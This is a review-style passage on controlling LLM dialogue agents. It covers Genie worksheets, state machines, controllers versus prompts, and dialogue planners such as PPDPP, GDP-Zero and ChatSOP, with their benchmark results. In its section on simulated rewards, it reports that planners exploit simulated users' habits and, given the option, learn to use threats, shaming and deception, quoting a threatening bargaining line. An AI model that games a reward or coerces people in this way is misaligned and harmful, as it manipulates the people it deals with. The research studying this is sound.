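With Genie Worksheets, the designer declares what a task requires and a program works out the next move. *Controllable and Reliable Knowledge-Intensive Task-Oriented Conversational Agents with Declarative Genie Worksheets* (Joshi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a worksheet as a list of fields, each with a type, the conditions under which it applies, and the actions to take once it is filled. For the bank, the designer would declare the date of birth and phone number, a consent field that applies only when both are correct, and the operation that sets the password.

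A language model turns each message into updates to the fields. The program then goes through the same routine every time:

1. If the user asked a question, look up the answer and report it, or ask for any detail that the search still needs.
2. Ask the user to confirm new values that require confirmation, and carry out the actions attached to the others.
3. Carry out the final action of every completed worksheet.
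4. Ask for the first required field that is still empty.

The result is a short list of acts, such as reporting the card fee and asking for the phone number. A second call to the model puts these acts into words. The question about card fees therefore needs no separate rule.

On the banking part of StarV2, a benchmark of task dialogues, GPT-4 Turbo with the policy in its prompt scored 55.1 out of 100 for choosing the right act. With Genie, it scored 82.5. The best earlier system, which combined training with a programmed policy, scored 65.0. Joshi and colleagues also had 62 people use either a Genie agent or GPT-4 Turbo with access to the same information.

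| Users who reached their goal | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo with Genie |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reservation | 54.5% | 91.6% |
| University support ticket | 0% | 80.0% |
| Course enrolment | 10.0% | 80.0% |

Each percentage comes from only about ten people, but the gaps are too large to be chance. On its own, GPT-4 Turbo often submitted a form too early or without asking for confirmation. Its choice of acts also became 43% less accurate over a conversation, compared with about 8% for Genie. GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model, and a current one would probably do better on its own.

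### Keeping the stages outside the model

*A Constraint-Driven Conversational Architecture for Staged Task Interaction Using Large Language Models* (Ilagan and Ilagan, 2026) describes a system in which a controller, never the model, determines the state. Before each reply, the controller classifies the user's request, checks the user's work against the requirements of the current stage, and lists the actions and information that the stage permits. The model writes a reply from this material alone. The controller then checks the reply, replaces it if it breaks a rule, and updates the state.

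One example is a coach for people who want to find out whether a business idea has customers. A user at the first stage, describing the problem, asks for interview questions, which belong two stages later. The controller finds that the description names no target group, situation or concrete difficulty, so it stays at the first stage and has the model ask for them.

Withholding information is a strong safeguard for a bank balance because the model cannot know the balance unless the program supplies it. A language model can write interview questions from its training, so withholding them is a weaker safeguard and the design depends on the final check. That check may be a keyword filter or a second classifier, and either can miss a violation. Ilagan and Ilagan describe the architecture and work through an example, but they did not test it with users or compare it with a prompt.

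### A careful prompt against a state machine

*Adding Determinism to a Dialogue Agent for a Robotic Environment* (Garcia, Cocola and Aceta, 2026) directly compares two agents built for an operator who teaches an industrial robot arm by moving objects from one area to another. Each agent talks with the operator and tells the robot when a series of demonstrations starts, when the objects are in place, when each demonstration starts and ends, and when the series is over. These commands must come in the right order.

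The first agent makes one call to a language model for each message. Its prompt contains the agent's role, examples, the permitted commands and the conditions for each, and instructions for when a condition is not met. The agent can read the recent history but has no separate record of progress. The state machine agent makes two calls for each message. The first call identifies the command the operator intends, which a program then checks against the current state. The second call writes the reply.

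The researchers tested six open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters, and ran two of them both with and without reasoning. Each agent handled 166 inputs from five kinds of conversation: a smooth run, an unsure operator, commands out of order, many repeated demonstrations, and vague answers mixed with attempts to manipulate the agent. One human reviewer judged the commands and replies. The table gives the share of correct commands, averaged over the five kinds.

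| Model | Prompt | State machine | Extra time per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 60.1% | 64.6% | 4.9 s |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 62.6% | 92.7% | 4.1 s |
| Mistral 7B | 73.3% | 83.8% | 2.5 s |
| Qwen3 8B | 77.2% | 88.8% | 2.8 s |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning | 86.1% | 90.7% | 6.3 s |
| Qwen3 14B | 76.1% | 88.3% | 3.7 s |
| Qwen3 14B, reasoning | 89.3% | 90.1% | 39.1 s |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 85.6% | 90.2% | 45.3 s |

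The state machine raised every average and the share of replies that fitted the situation. LLaMA 3.1 8B gained the most, and with the state machine it chose commands more accurately than any model that had only the prompt. With vague or manipulative input, its correct commands rose from 23 to 40 out of 45. The extra waiting time was tolerable for most models, but 39 or 45 seconds is far too long for a spoken conversation. Faster hardware would reduce the wait.

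The state machine agent did better on average but not in every kind of conversation, though Garcia and colleagues conclude that it is consistently better. In 40 comparisons of the two agents' commands, it did better in 29, equally well in 4 and worse in 7. With the state machine, LLaMA 3.2 3B fell from 24 to 18 correct out of 28 when commands came out of order, and GPT-OSS 20B fell from 54 to 48 out of 58 in the repeated demonstrations. Differences of one or two inputs mean little in such small sets, but each of these drops was six inputs.

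A state machine can block a command that comes too early, but it cannot supply the right one if the model has misunderstood the operator. In the repeated demonstrations, LLaMA 3.2 3B chose only 10 of 58 commands correctly with the prompt and 12 with the state machine.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the stored state, because the state machine agent also splits its work between two calls with narrower tasks. Two calls without a state machine might have achieved part of the gain. A second reviewer who did not know which agent wrote each reply would also have made the judgments more reliable.

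### Do stronger models still need the flow?

Apart from LLaMA 3.2 3B, the models that did best with the prompt gained least from the state machine. A similar pattern appears in customer support, but it depends on whether anything goes wrong. Balaji and colleagues used 703 simulated conversations to compare their controller with a single prompt containing the whole procedure. A conversation scored zero if the agent left out an operation, added one or changed the order.

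| Score from 0 to 1 | GPT-4o, prompt | GPT-4o, controller | GPT-4o-mini, prompt | GPT-4o-mini, controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing goes wrong | 0.871 | 0.873 | 0.720 | 0.718 |
| A company system fails | 0.511 | 0.857 | 0.326 | 0.816 |
| The customer lacks a detail | 0.309 | 0.530 | 0.263 | 0.414 |

Agents given only the prompt often continued after a failure or without a required detail, whereas the controller stopped. The researchers' company runs this kind of controller in its clients' contact centres, so it has an interest in the result.

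A newer model produced the opposite result. *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (Dennis, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 a procedure: all at once in its prompt, or one step at a time through LangGraph, a widely used framework for building such controllers. The comparison used 200 simulated conversations for each combination of method and procedure.

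| Failed conversations | Whole procedure in the prompt | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Travel booking (14 steps) | 11.5% | 24.0% |
| Technical support for Zoom (14 steps) | 0.5% | 9.0% |
| Insurance claims (55 steps) | 5.0% | 17.0% |

Claude Sonnet also acted as the judge, but GPT-4.1 likewise rated the prompt better for completing the task, using information correctly and staying consistent. The prompt cost 30% to 40% more per conversation because the model had to read the whole procedure before every reply.

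The two controllers choose the next step differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Balaji and colleagues' program checks a definite result from the company's systems, such as whether a loan's risk level is acceptable. In Dennis and colleagues' LangGraph version, another call to Claude read the conversation and picked the branch, so the transitions still depended on a model's judgment. A wrong choice could skip a phase or start a loop, and in one conversation the agent asked the same question three times before offering any options.

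Their result is good evidence that dividing a procedure into steps can worsen the performance of a model that can handle the whole procedure. It is weaker evidence for their broader conclusion that such controllers have become unnecessary. A model can get a high rating for the conversation and still perform a forbidden operation, and for a password change the bank needs a guarantee that this will never happen.

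### Keeping to the phases but not to the style

A flow can control the course of a conversation but have little influence on its style. *Ontology-Driven Control of Conversational Agents with a Use-Case for Job Interview Practice* (Gendron, Guibon and d'Aquin, 2026) describes an interviewer built on an ontology, a formal description of concepts and rules from which a program can draw conclusions. The interview has five phases: small talk, the candidate's background, a technical discussion, a controversial topic and a summary. After a set number of messages from the candidate, the program moves to the next phase and gives the model a new prompt.

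The ontology also sets the language level, emotional load and polarity (negative, neutral or positive) of each reply. For example, if a candidate in the second phase has recently written at an intermediate level or below, the next reply should use elementary language. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow such instructions, and three people held 30 conversations with the original and trained versions.

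The agent reliably followed the phases, though the researchers give no figure for this. The table shows how often its replies had the requested emotional qualities.

| Judged by | Load, original | Load, trained | Polarity, original | Polarity, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic classifiers | 24% | 18% | 34% | 40% |
| Three people | 63–85% | 64–77% | 27–35% | 30–45% |

Control of polarity was very weak, since random choice among the three polarities would match the request about a third of the time. Language level was also hard to control. In separate tests on single replies, training raised the match from 18% to 29% across six levels. The model tended to begin with praise or encouragement, which the classifiers labelled as emotional and positive even when the rest of the reply was neutral. This may explain why people judged the emotional load more favourably.

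The phases were also easy to control because the program changed them by counting messages, so the model never had to judge whether a topic was finished. A fixed count can cut off a good answer or prolong an exhausted topic, and the evaluation did not measure either error.

### Who writes the flow, and how much of it?

Writing a complete flow takes expert time. For *Script-Strategy Aligned Generation* (Sun, de Wit and colleagues, 2024), fifteen people with psychology degrees wrote branching dialogues for a chatbot that encourages physical activity. In an experiment with 43 participants, language models that used these scripts did better on empathy and adherence to therapeutic principles than a chatbot that followed the scripts rigidly. They also did better than a model without scripts.

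The researchers then asked the experts to write only the topics, key questions and optional advice. The model chose a strategy for each reply, such as reflecting back what the user had said, and wrote the rest. In a ten-day study with 21 people, this version did about as well as the fully scripted one with less than 40% as much expert-written text, though a study that small could easily miss a moderate difference.

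Designers can also have a model draft the flow. Balaji and colleagues generated ten business procedures in under an hour and estimate that experts would have needed weeks. Five contact-centre workers reviewed each draft and unanimously accepted four. These drafts only had to be plausible, whereas a real bank's flow has to match the bank's rules.

### Too many paths to write down

The number of possible conversations grows quickly even in a simple task. A travel-booking flowchart in *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (2026) has 86 paths, not counting loops. A dialogue tree would have to spell out every one. A state machine is more compact because different paths can share a state, but it also grows if users can give their details in any order. With *n* details, each either known or unknown, there are 2ⁿ combinations, so ten details give 1,024.

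Genie avoids this growth because the designer writes one declaration for each detail, and the program works out after every message which details are missing. Nobody has to write a rule for each of the 1,024 combinations. Joshi and colleagues' course-enrolment assistant has 52 fields, too many for any designer to cover by listing combinations. Their policy for the StarV2 banking task takes 9 lines, compared with 31 in the earlier programmable system. However, performance fell slightly when an application needed seven worksheets instead of two.

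### When the user does something unexpected

*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) objects that existing state machines for language models fix their structure before a task begins and cannot change it in response to what happens. Ilagan and Ilagan concede that their design may be too rigid for creative or exploratory work, where nobody can specify the valid sequences in advance. Declaring fields does not remove this rigidity either. In the support-ticket application, 21% of Genie's errors occurred because a user refused to give a required detail and the agent could not continue.

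An early way to handle digressions was to manage topics separately from the replies. *DiagGPT* (Cao, 2023) adds a topic manager, which calls GPT-4 after each message to decide whether to stay on the current topic, finish it, open a new one or return to an old one. A program keeps the topics in a stack, with the current one on top. If a patient asks about COVID-19 while describing symptoms, the question goes on top of the stack, and the system returns to its checklist after answering.

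In 20 simulated tasks, DiagGPT and GPT-4 alone both covered every item on the checklist, so the tasks left little room for improvement. DiagGPT took an average of 7.0 rounds and GPT-4 took 7.7. DiagGPT did better in human evaluation on 15 of the 20 tasks. Cao used a simplified version of DiagGPT for this test and demonstrated the handling of digressions only with examples.

### When the model misreads the user

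Strict enforcement can make a misunderstanding more harmful, because the program's decision is binding even when it is based on the wrong event. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested this on simulated purchasing projects with 44 user messages each. A model matched every message to a step, and a program blocked any step that the current state ruled out. With standard wording, the success rate was 100%. When another model reworded the messages, about 98% of the matches were still correct, but the success rate fell to 78%.

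An error rate of just over 2% amounts to about one misread message per project, and a single misreading can make the project fail. For example, the program may conclude that the user is asking about a finished step and skip an unfinished one. Even so, the same model did better with the program than with only the conversation history, where it succeeded in 50% of the reworded projects.

Joshi and colleagues' parser interpreted 91.4% of messages correctly in the user study, and their design lets users catch the errors. When a Genie agent answers a question, it restates the question as interpreted, and it asks for confirmation before any action with lasting effects. A customer who said "I suppose so" would then see exactly what the bank was about to change. Each confirmation adds a message to the conversation, so a designer has to decide which mistakes are serious enough to justify one.

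## Can a planner choose the model's next move?

A hand-written flow works when someone can specify the right move in advance. That is rarely possible in bargaining, persuasion or emotional support, because the best move depends on how the other person will react. A planner is a controller that chooses the next dialogue act to serve a later goal. It may learn from practice conversations or simulate possible continuations before each reply. A language model then puts the chosen act into words.

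### Why the best next move can be a mistake

Suppose a seller wants $600 for a bicycle. If the buyer's agent offers $500 at once, the seller has a 90% chance of accepting, so the offer saves $90 on average. The agent could instead ask about the bicycle's condition, which saves nothing on this turn. Half the time, the seller then admits that the gears are worn and has a 90% chance of accepting $400. The rest of the time, the gears are fine and the agent offers $500 as before. Asking first saves ½ × $180 + ½ × $90 = $135 on average. A greedy policy, which picks the act with the best immediate result, makes the offer at once and saves $45 less on average.

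A planner tries to maximize the total reward from turn *t* onwards:

*R*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

Here *r*ₜ is the reward at turn *t*, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The arithmetic is easy once you know the probabilities, but a real agent does not know how a seller will respond. Most of the planners below get their estimates from a language model that plays the other person.

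### A small network that learns by practice

The design that needs the least computing power uses a small trained network to choose the dialogue act. *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces PPDPP, a planner built on RoBERTa, a language model far smaller than ChatGPT. PPDPP reads the conversation and picks an act from a fixed list, such as 11 bargaining strategies. A program converts the choice into a written instruction, and ChatGPT writes the reply.

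The network first learns to imitate the acts in human conversations. It then practises, with one copy of ChatGPT as the agent and another as the user. After each exchange, a third copy answers ten times how close the conversation is to its goal, and a program averages the answers. The conversation ends when the average reaches a threshold or after eight exchanges. The last average is the reward, and each earlier exchange costs a small penalty, such as 0.1. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ by

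θ ← θ + α *R*ₜ ∇ log π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ)

where π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) is the probability of choosing act *a*ₜ after conversation *s*ₜ, and α sets the size of the step. Acts that lead to high rewards become more likely. (The paper prints a minus sign, which would make them less likely.) After training, the planner needs no simulations.

| Simulated conversations | ChatGPT alone | PPDPP, imitation only | PPDPP, imitation and practice |
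|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support: success | 76.9% | 73.1% | 84.6% |
| Language tutoring: success | 69.0% | 79.6% | 84.1% |
| Bargaining: deals reached | 38.3% | 66.5% | 61.2% |
| Bargaining: price score | 0.159 | 0.228 | 0.338 |

The price score is 1 if the buyer pays their own target price, and 0 if they pay the seller's target price or the deal fails. Practice made the buyer's agent tougher, so it reached fewer deals but got better prices. The average score per completed deal, which is the price score divided by the share of negotiations that ended in a deal, rose from 0.34 to 0.55. A customer who mainly wanted the bicycle would have been better off with the version that only imitated people, because it reached more deals.

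Human judges also preferred PPDPP overall, but by varying margins. In bargaining, they preferred PPDPP to one prompting method in 62% of comparisons and preferred the prompting method in 4%. When they compared it with a second prompting method, they preferred PPDPP in 27% of comparisons and the prompting method in 21%.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Search needs no training but takes much more computation for each reply. *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning* (Yu, Chen and Yu, 2023) uses it for persuasion because learning from human examples had worked poorly. Classifiers predicted a human persuader's next act correctly at most 25% of the time, and persuaders differ so much that the human's choice may not be the best one.

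Their system, GDP-Zero, uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from programs that play Go. The root of the tree is the current conversation, and each branch is an act the agent could choose. The program repeats four steps:

1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, it follows the act with the highest selection score at each point until it reaches a point it has not yet explored.
2. **Expansion.** The language model proposes acts for that point, and the program adds them as branches.
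3. **Simulation.** The model writes what the agent and the user might say, and the program estimates how well the conversation is going. Some systems simulate the conversation to its end. GDP-Zero asks the simulated user ten times for a donation and converts the answers into a value *v* between −1 and 1.
4. **Back-propagation.** The program uses *v* to update every act on the path it followed.

The selection score of act *a* at point *s* is

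*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* · √(Σ *N*(*s*, *b*)) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*))

*Q* is the average value of the act so far, *N* is the number of visits, and the sum covers all acts *b* available at that point. The first term favours acts that have done well, and the second favours acts that the search has rarely tried. The constant *c* sets the balance. (Go programs also multiply the second term by the prior probability of the move, which the printed formula leaves out.)

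Suppose the bicycle buyer's agent has completed nine rounds with *c* = 1. The table shows the three possible first acts and what has followed one of them.

| Act | Visits | Average value | Selection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about the condition | 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 + 3/6 = 1.00 |
| … then offer $400 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 + 2/4 = 1.10 |
| … then offer $500 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 + 2/2 = 1.40 |
| Offer $500 at once | 3 | 0.40 | 0.40 + 3/4 = 1.15 |
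| Mention a cheaper bicycle | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 + 3/2 = 1.80 |

In the tenth round, the search tries the cheaper bicycle because it has hardly explored that act. This time the simulated seller takes offence, and the estimate is −0.50. The act now has two visits, and its average falls to 0.30 + (−0.50 − 0.30)/2 = −0.10. With ten visits in total, the scores of the three possible first acts become 1.03, 1.19 and 0.95, so the search tries the immediate offer next. If the search stopped here, the agent would ask about the condition, because the final choice is the act with the most visits.

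A program searching over Go moves can compute exactly what each move does to the board, but one searching over dialogue has to simulate the user's replies. If a simulated reply is unlikely, the error affects everything simulated after it. GDP-Zero therefore stores dialogue acts in its tree instead of sentences and generates up to three versions of the wording at each point. Yu and colleagues found that this approach contributed most to making replies persuasive.

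GDP-Zero's gains were small for the time its search took. With ChatGPT as the judge, its replies beat unplanned ones in 50.7% of comparisons after 5 rounds of search, which is close to chance. They won 59.3% after 50 rounds, but each reply took 740 seconds.

Yu and colleagues also tested the system with people, using ten rounds and about 35 seconds per reply. Forty people talked with GDP-Zero and 35 with ChatGPT alone. They rated GDP-Zero as more convincing (4.38 against 4.10 out of 5) and less manipulative (2.29 against 2.96). Their average stated probability of donating was 0.79 with GDP-Zero and 0.73 with ChatGPT, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

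### Searching only when unsure

*Planning Like Human* (He, Liao and colleagues, 2024) combines the two designs in a system called DPDP. A small trained network chooses the act when its confidence is high, and tree search chooses it otherwise. The network learns first from existing conversations and then from search results. Adjusting the share of acts left to search shows how the extra computation affects results.

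| Who chooses the act | Emotional support: success | Bargaining: deals reached | Bargaining: price score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network only | 90.0% | 74.5% | 0.411 |
| Search for about half of the acts | 96.9% | 94.7% | 0.312 |
| Search only | 99.2% | 97.3% | 0.273 |

In bargaining, more search led to more deals at worse prices, with the average score per deal falling from 0.55 to 0.28. Search therefore made DPDP more willing to settle, whereas practice made PPDPP tougher. In tutoring, mixing the two methods succeeded in 98.2% of cases and search alone in 97.3%, a difference of one pupil in 113.

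With search alone, the average emotional-support conversation reached its goal in 2.13 exchanges. A person in distress is unlikely to feel better that quickly, which suggests that the simulated users were too easy to satisfy.

### ChatSOP: predicting a procedure and searching within it

These planners may choose any act on their list at any time. That can work in persuasion, but a bank has to check a customer's identity before it activates a credit card. *ChatSOP* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2025) adds a standard operating procedure to the search. The procedure is a graph whose nodes are agent acts, such as "verify identity", and user states, such as "cardholder". Its edges show which nodes may follow each node.

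A language model builds the graph, instead of a person writing it by hand. A designer supplies the task, the acts and the possible user states, and the model predicts the edges before the conversation starts. To train and test this approach, Li and colleagues built a Chinese dataset of 3,114 dialogues covering 53 tasks in 32 fields. GPT-4o drafted the procedures and dialogues, and human annotators corrected them. In a check of 300 samples, accuracy was 91% before correction and 98% after.

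The predicted graphs contained many errors, so a bank would still have to check one before relying on it. Li and colleagues compared complete paths in the predicted and correct graphs, using an F1 score that penalizes both wrong and missing paths. GPT-4o scored 71.9 out of 100 without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised Llama3-8B from 31.2 to 70.2 and Qwen1.5-72B to 77.0, the best result.

During the conversation, the search looks up the current position in the graph and considers acts from the next two levels. The model may also propose acts that are not in the graph, such as answering a question or trying again to persuade a hesitant customer, so the graph guides the search but does not strictly confine it. A state machine, by contrast, can block every forbidden move. The search is small, with three rounds per decision and at most three candidate acts at each point.

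Li and colleagues describe the value of an act as a combination of how logical the model judges it to be and whether it leads to success. But they set the weight λ to 1, which removes the success term from their formula. If their program follows the formula, the search favored acts the model judged logical and gave no separate credit for reaching the goal.

The table shows how often the agent chose the same act as the annotated dialogue. In the first column, the model reasons step by step without a procedure.

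| Model | No procedure | Procedure in the prompt | Procedure and search | Whole dialogues correct, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.64% | 82.09% | 86.37% | 46.29% |
| GPT-3.5 | 48.57% | 63.24% | 76.52% | 38.45% |
| Llama3-70B | 65.43% | 52.24% | 78.35% | 31.87% |
| Llama3-8B | 31.79% | 38.72% | 46.85% | 3.76% |

The paper's headline gain of 27.95% is in percentage points, from 48.57% to 76.52% for GPT-3.5. Putting the procedure in the prompt added 14.67 points, and search added the other 13.28. For GPT-4o, search added only 4.28 points. Llama3-70B did worse with the procedure in its prompt, which Li and colleagues do not explain, but it did best with the search.

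Planning did not make up for a weak model. With the full method, Llama3-70B still scored 31.5 points higher than Llama3-8B, probably because the model also has to propose the acts, simulate the user and judge the results.

Even GPT-4o got every act right in fewer than half of the dialogues, partly because several acts may be reasonable when a customer hesitates. It matched the annotation on only 60.4% of the acts outside the procedure. But it also missed nearly a tenth of the procedure's steps, where the order matters.

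Li and colleagues tested ChatSOP's graphs and its search separately. Better graphs generally led to more correct dialogues, with rank correlations of 0.88 for Qwen1.5-72B and 0.75 for GPT-3.5, but the comparison used only six sets of graphs, and the weakest ones made little difference. They also replaced the search with Tree of Thoughts, another way of exploring alternatives. On Llama3-70B, 41% of conversations reached their goal without errors with ChatSOP's search, 39% with Tree of Thoughts and 22% with only the procedure in the prompt.

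The search raised the cost per exchange from $0.055 to $0.456 and the time from 2.6 to 19.5 seconds. At the dataset's average of 7.67 exchanges, a conversation would cost about $3.50. Tree of Thoughts was even slower and more expensive.

ChatSOP also beat DPDP, by 86.37% to 72.29% with GPT-4o. But Li and colleagues had adapted DPDP to work without training, so it lacked the trained network that normally makes most of its quick decisions. All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4o and Qwen1.5-72B, which did best with only the procedure in the prompt, gained about 4 points each from search, so a current model might also gain little.

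### Newer planners and near-perfect scores

Two planners presented at the AAAI conference in 2026 reportedly improve on DPDP. *A General Highly Accurate Online Planning Method Integrating Large Language Models*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, describes NRPA-GD, which needs no training. It simulates whole conversations and keeps the most successful sequence of acts. For each act in that sequence, it raises the act's weight by α(1 − *P*), where *P* is the act's current probability, and lowers the weights of the other available acts in proportion to their own probabilities. Later simulations therefore stay closer to what has worked. A second level repeats the whole process ten times and learns from the best results.

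With ChatGPT as the judge, persuasive replies planned with NRPA-GD beat unplanned ones in 68.6% of comparisons after 239 seconds of search, and in 77.5% after 1,039 seconds. Replies planned with GDP-Zero won 58.7% of comparisons after 636 seconds. NRPA-GD also succeeded in every simulated case of emotional support, tutoring and bargaining.

The perfect scores are probably due more to an easy test than to excellent teaching. The average tutoring session needed only 1.03 exchanges, so nearly every simulated pupil succeeded after a single message. Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model that could not complete the emotional-support task, also had a 100% success rate in tutoring. People did evaluate the conversations, but they compared only the system's two levels with each other.

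Rakib, Mehrish and colleagues, in *DialogXpert*, try to keep the benefit of looking ahead without the cost of search. A language model proposes four acts, and a small trained network estimates the long-term value of each and usually picks the best. The proposals also take account of a running record of the user's emotions. Choosing an act takes about 4 calls to a language model, compared with about 30 for DPDP's search. (*Dynamic Cognitive Planning for Cognitive-Functional Dialogue* describes a related planner that models how the user's thinking changes during the conversation.)

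With Vicuna-13B, DialogXpert reached a deal in 94.2% of bargaining cases. Rakib and colleagues report 61.2% for PPDPP with the same model, but they copied that figure from Deng and colleagues, who obtained it with ChatGPT playing every role. Part of the gap may therefore come from a different simulated seller. In the fairest comparison, Rakib and colleagues ran both planners with Vicuna-13B on only 20 emotional-support dialogues. Human judges preferred DialogXpert overall in 51% of comparisons and PPDPP in 41%.

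### Planners learn what simulated users like

These high scores are all open to doubt because a planner can succeed by exploiting the habits of the model that plays the user. *Simulated Rewards, Skewed Strategies* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in PPDPP, GDP-Zero, DPDP and TRIP (a trained planner that infers what the user is thinking). The tests covered bargaining, emotional support and persuasion, with models from three families (GPT-4.1, LLaMA3-70B and Qwen-32B).

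Entropy, which ERGO uses to measure uncertainty about tokens, here measures the variety of a planner's strategies. It is calculated from the share of turns on which the planner uses each strategy, and it is zero if the planner always uses the same one. A second measure, preference bias, compares the strategies a planner selects with those that suit the context, and a higher score means a stronger bias. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1 on two of the tasks.

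| Planner | Persuasion: bias | Persuasion: entropy | Emotional support: bias | Emotional support: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 1.02 | 2.08 | 1.38 | 1.32 |
| PPDPP | 2.92 | 0.26 | 1.61 | 1.28 |
| TRIP | 1.51 | 1.39 | 1.80 | 1.20 |
| GDP-Zero | 1.20 | 1.91 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| DPDP | 1.20 | 1.94 | 1.32 | 1.04 |

PPDPP's entropy in persuasion is very low, at 0.26. If the unit is bits, a planner that used one strategy about 96% of the time and another for the rest would have the same entropy.

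In all 36 combinations of planner, task and model family, the planner's strategies were less varied than those of the same model with a plain prompt. PPDPP and TRIP also showed more preference bias than the plain prompt in all 18 of their combinations. GDP-Zero and DPDP showed more bias in 11 of theirs and less in the other 7, including every combination for emotional support. Huang and colleagues' conclusion that all the planners are strongly biased therefore fits the trained planners better than those that search.

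A narrow set of strategies is not necessarily a fault, since one approach may work best. The next experiment is more worrying because it shows how much the choice of strategy depends on which model plays the user. Huang and colleagues assigned the three models to the roles of agent, user and judge in all 27 possible ways, which made 324 experiments across four planners and three tasks. They compared the resulting mixtures of strategies on a scale where 1 means identical.

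In bargaining, the similarity was 0.6 to 0.8 when only the agent or the judge changed, but 0.2 to 0.4 when the user changed. In emotional support, changing the user lowered it to between 0.1 and 0.3. A planner that had learned general ways to comfort people should not change its approach so much when a different model plays the person in distress.

Giving the simulated users varied personalities did not reduce the bias. Huang and colleagues wrote profiles based on personality traits and decision-making styles, and bias rose in all 36 combinations. They suggest that clear personalities make users more predictable and so easier to exploit, but they found no statistically significant difference.

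### When threats work in simulation

A strategy can work on a simulated user and still be unacceptable. Huang and colleagues added unacceptable options to the planners' lists, including threats in bargaining, minimizing the person's problem in emotional support, and shaming and deception in persuasion. They then trained two planners for ten rounds with GPT-4.1 in the simulated roles. The planners increasingly chose the unacceptable strategies, and their success rates often rose as well.

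In one conversation, an agent bargaining for a sofa and loveseat warned the simulated seller that they might end up paying movers to clear the space, and later repeated "$420 right now or no deal". The seller came down from $550 to $420, though a real seller might have ended the conversation. Huang and colleagues attribute the concession to the compliance that training gives language models.

The reward did not discourage such tactics in this experiment, but the experiment does not show that ordinary planners would develop them. A planner can choose only from the acts on its list, and the researchers had to write special prompts to get the models to carry out the unacceptable ones. They also inferred the harm to real people without testing it. People who talked with GDP-Zero, whose list did not include the unacceptable acts, found it less manipulative than ChatGPT alone.

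Huang and colleagues propose two main corrections: training simulated users to resist the strategies the planner uses most, and rewarding success while penalizing concentration on a few strategies. They also call for people to check the results, but they did not test any of these ideas. The penalty would encourage the planner to use a wider range of strategies, including threats if they are on its list, so designers would have to remove unacceptable acts from the list first.

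A simpler safeguard would be to train a planner against one family of models, test it against another family, and then test it against people. A planner that had only learned the habits of its simulated users should do noticeably worse in the second test.

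## Should a controller advise the model, instruct it or reply in its place?

After a flow or a planner has chosen a move, a controller can use more or less authority to ensure that it is carried out. It can advise the model, which remains free to do something else. It can instruct the model to perform a particular act but leave the wording to the model. It can steer the model by changing its activations during generation, correct what the model has written before it takes effect, or reply itself without calling the model. Each increase in authority gives the model fewer chances to depart from the chosen move, even when that move is a bad one.

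### Advice that the model may ignore

Zhang and colleagues compared several levels of authority in their simulated purchasing projects, where an agent must carry out each step once, on request, and only when the steps before it are complete. They used the same projects but changed how the agent received the record of completed steps. The table shows how often Qwen3-235B, without reasoning, completed a project with no errors.

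| What the agent receives | Projects without an error |
|---|---|
| The conversation only | 38% |
| The conversation and an accurate checklist | 55% |
| The conversation and a directive on each turn, such as "already done" | 84% |
| The same directives, with a program that refuses forbidden steps | 98% |

In one project, the user mentioned a finished step again without asking for it to be repeated. The agent with the checklist replied that the step was already marked as done, then repeated it anyway. When given a directive, the agent did not repeat the step. The 98% mainly measures the program, because a policy that attempted every requested step and remembered nothing would score 99% with the program in front of it. When the agent reasoned before each reply, directives alone and directives with refusals no longer differed significantly.

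Agents can also disregard direct suggestions. Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents*, describe a controller that told a coding agent when to stop working on a software problem. The agent followed 6.5% of the suggestions, and the controller saved 9.1% of the tokens instead of the forecast 42.4%. A version that ended the work itself saved 36.5%. With that version, the agent solved the problem in 40.0% of runs, compared with 43.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. But more than half of the saving came from 12 of the 60 runs, which ended at the first step, so some of them probably ended too early.

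The 6.5% therefore applies to one agent and one kind of suggestion. The directives in the purchasing projects worked much better, perhaps because they answered a question the agent faced on that turn, whereas following a suggestion to stop meant abandoning its task.

### Instructing: DREAM and the motivational interview

*DREAM* (Galland, Pelachaud and Pecune, June 2026) describes a virtual counsellor for motivational interviews, in which a counsellor helps people find their own reasons for changing a habit such as smoking. These interviews have four phases: building a relationship, finding a focus, drawing out reasons for change, and planning. The phases overlap, and a counsellor may have to return to an earlier one.

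DREAM chooses the counsellor's next act at two levels. Every three turns, a master policy θ selects one of six sub-policies, ψ₁ to ψ₆. It sees only three counts, *m*: how often the patient has shared personal information, expressed a feeling and reached a new insight. The selected sub-policy then chooses an act on every turn from the recent context *s*, which consists of each side's last act, the turn number and a numerical summary of the last three utterances:

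*A* = θ(*m*), *a* = ψ_A(*s*)

The act *a* is one of 13, such as reflecting what the patient said, asking about emotions or giving a solution. A language model receives the act with examples and writes the reply.

Both levels learn from simulated patients. The reward depends on what the patient does:

- 50 points for each expression of feeling, until there are two
- then 100 points for each piece of personal information, until there are two
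- then 150 points for each insight, until there are two
- 200 points for planning a change once all of these are complete
- 5 points more or less whenever the patient speaks for or against changing

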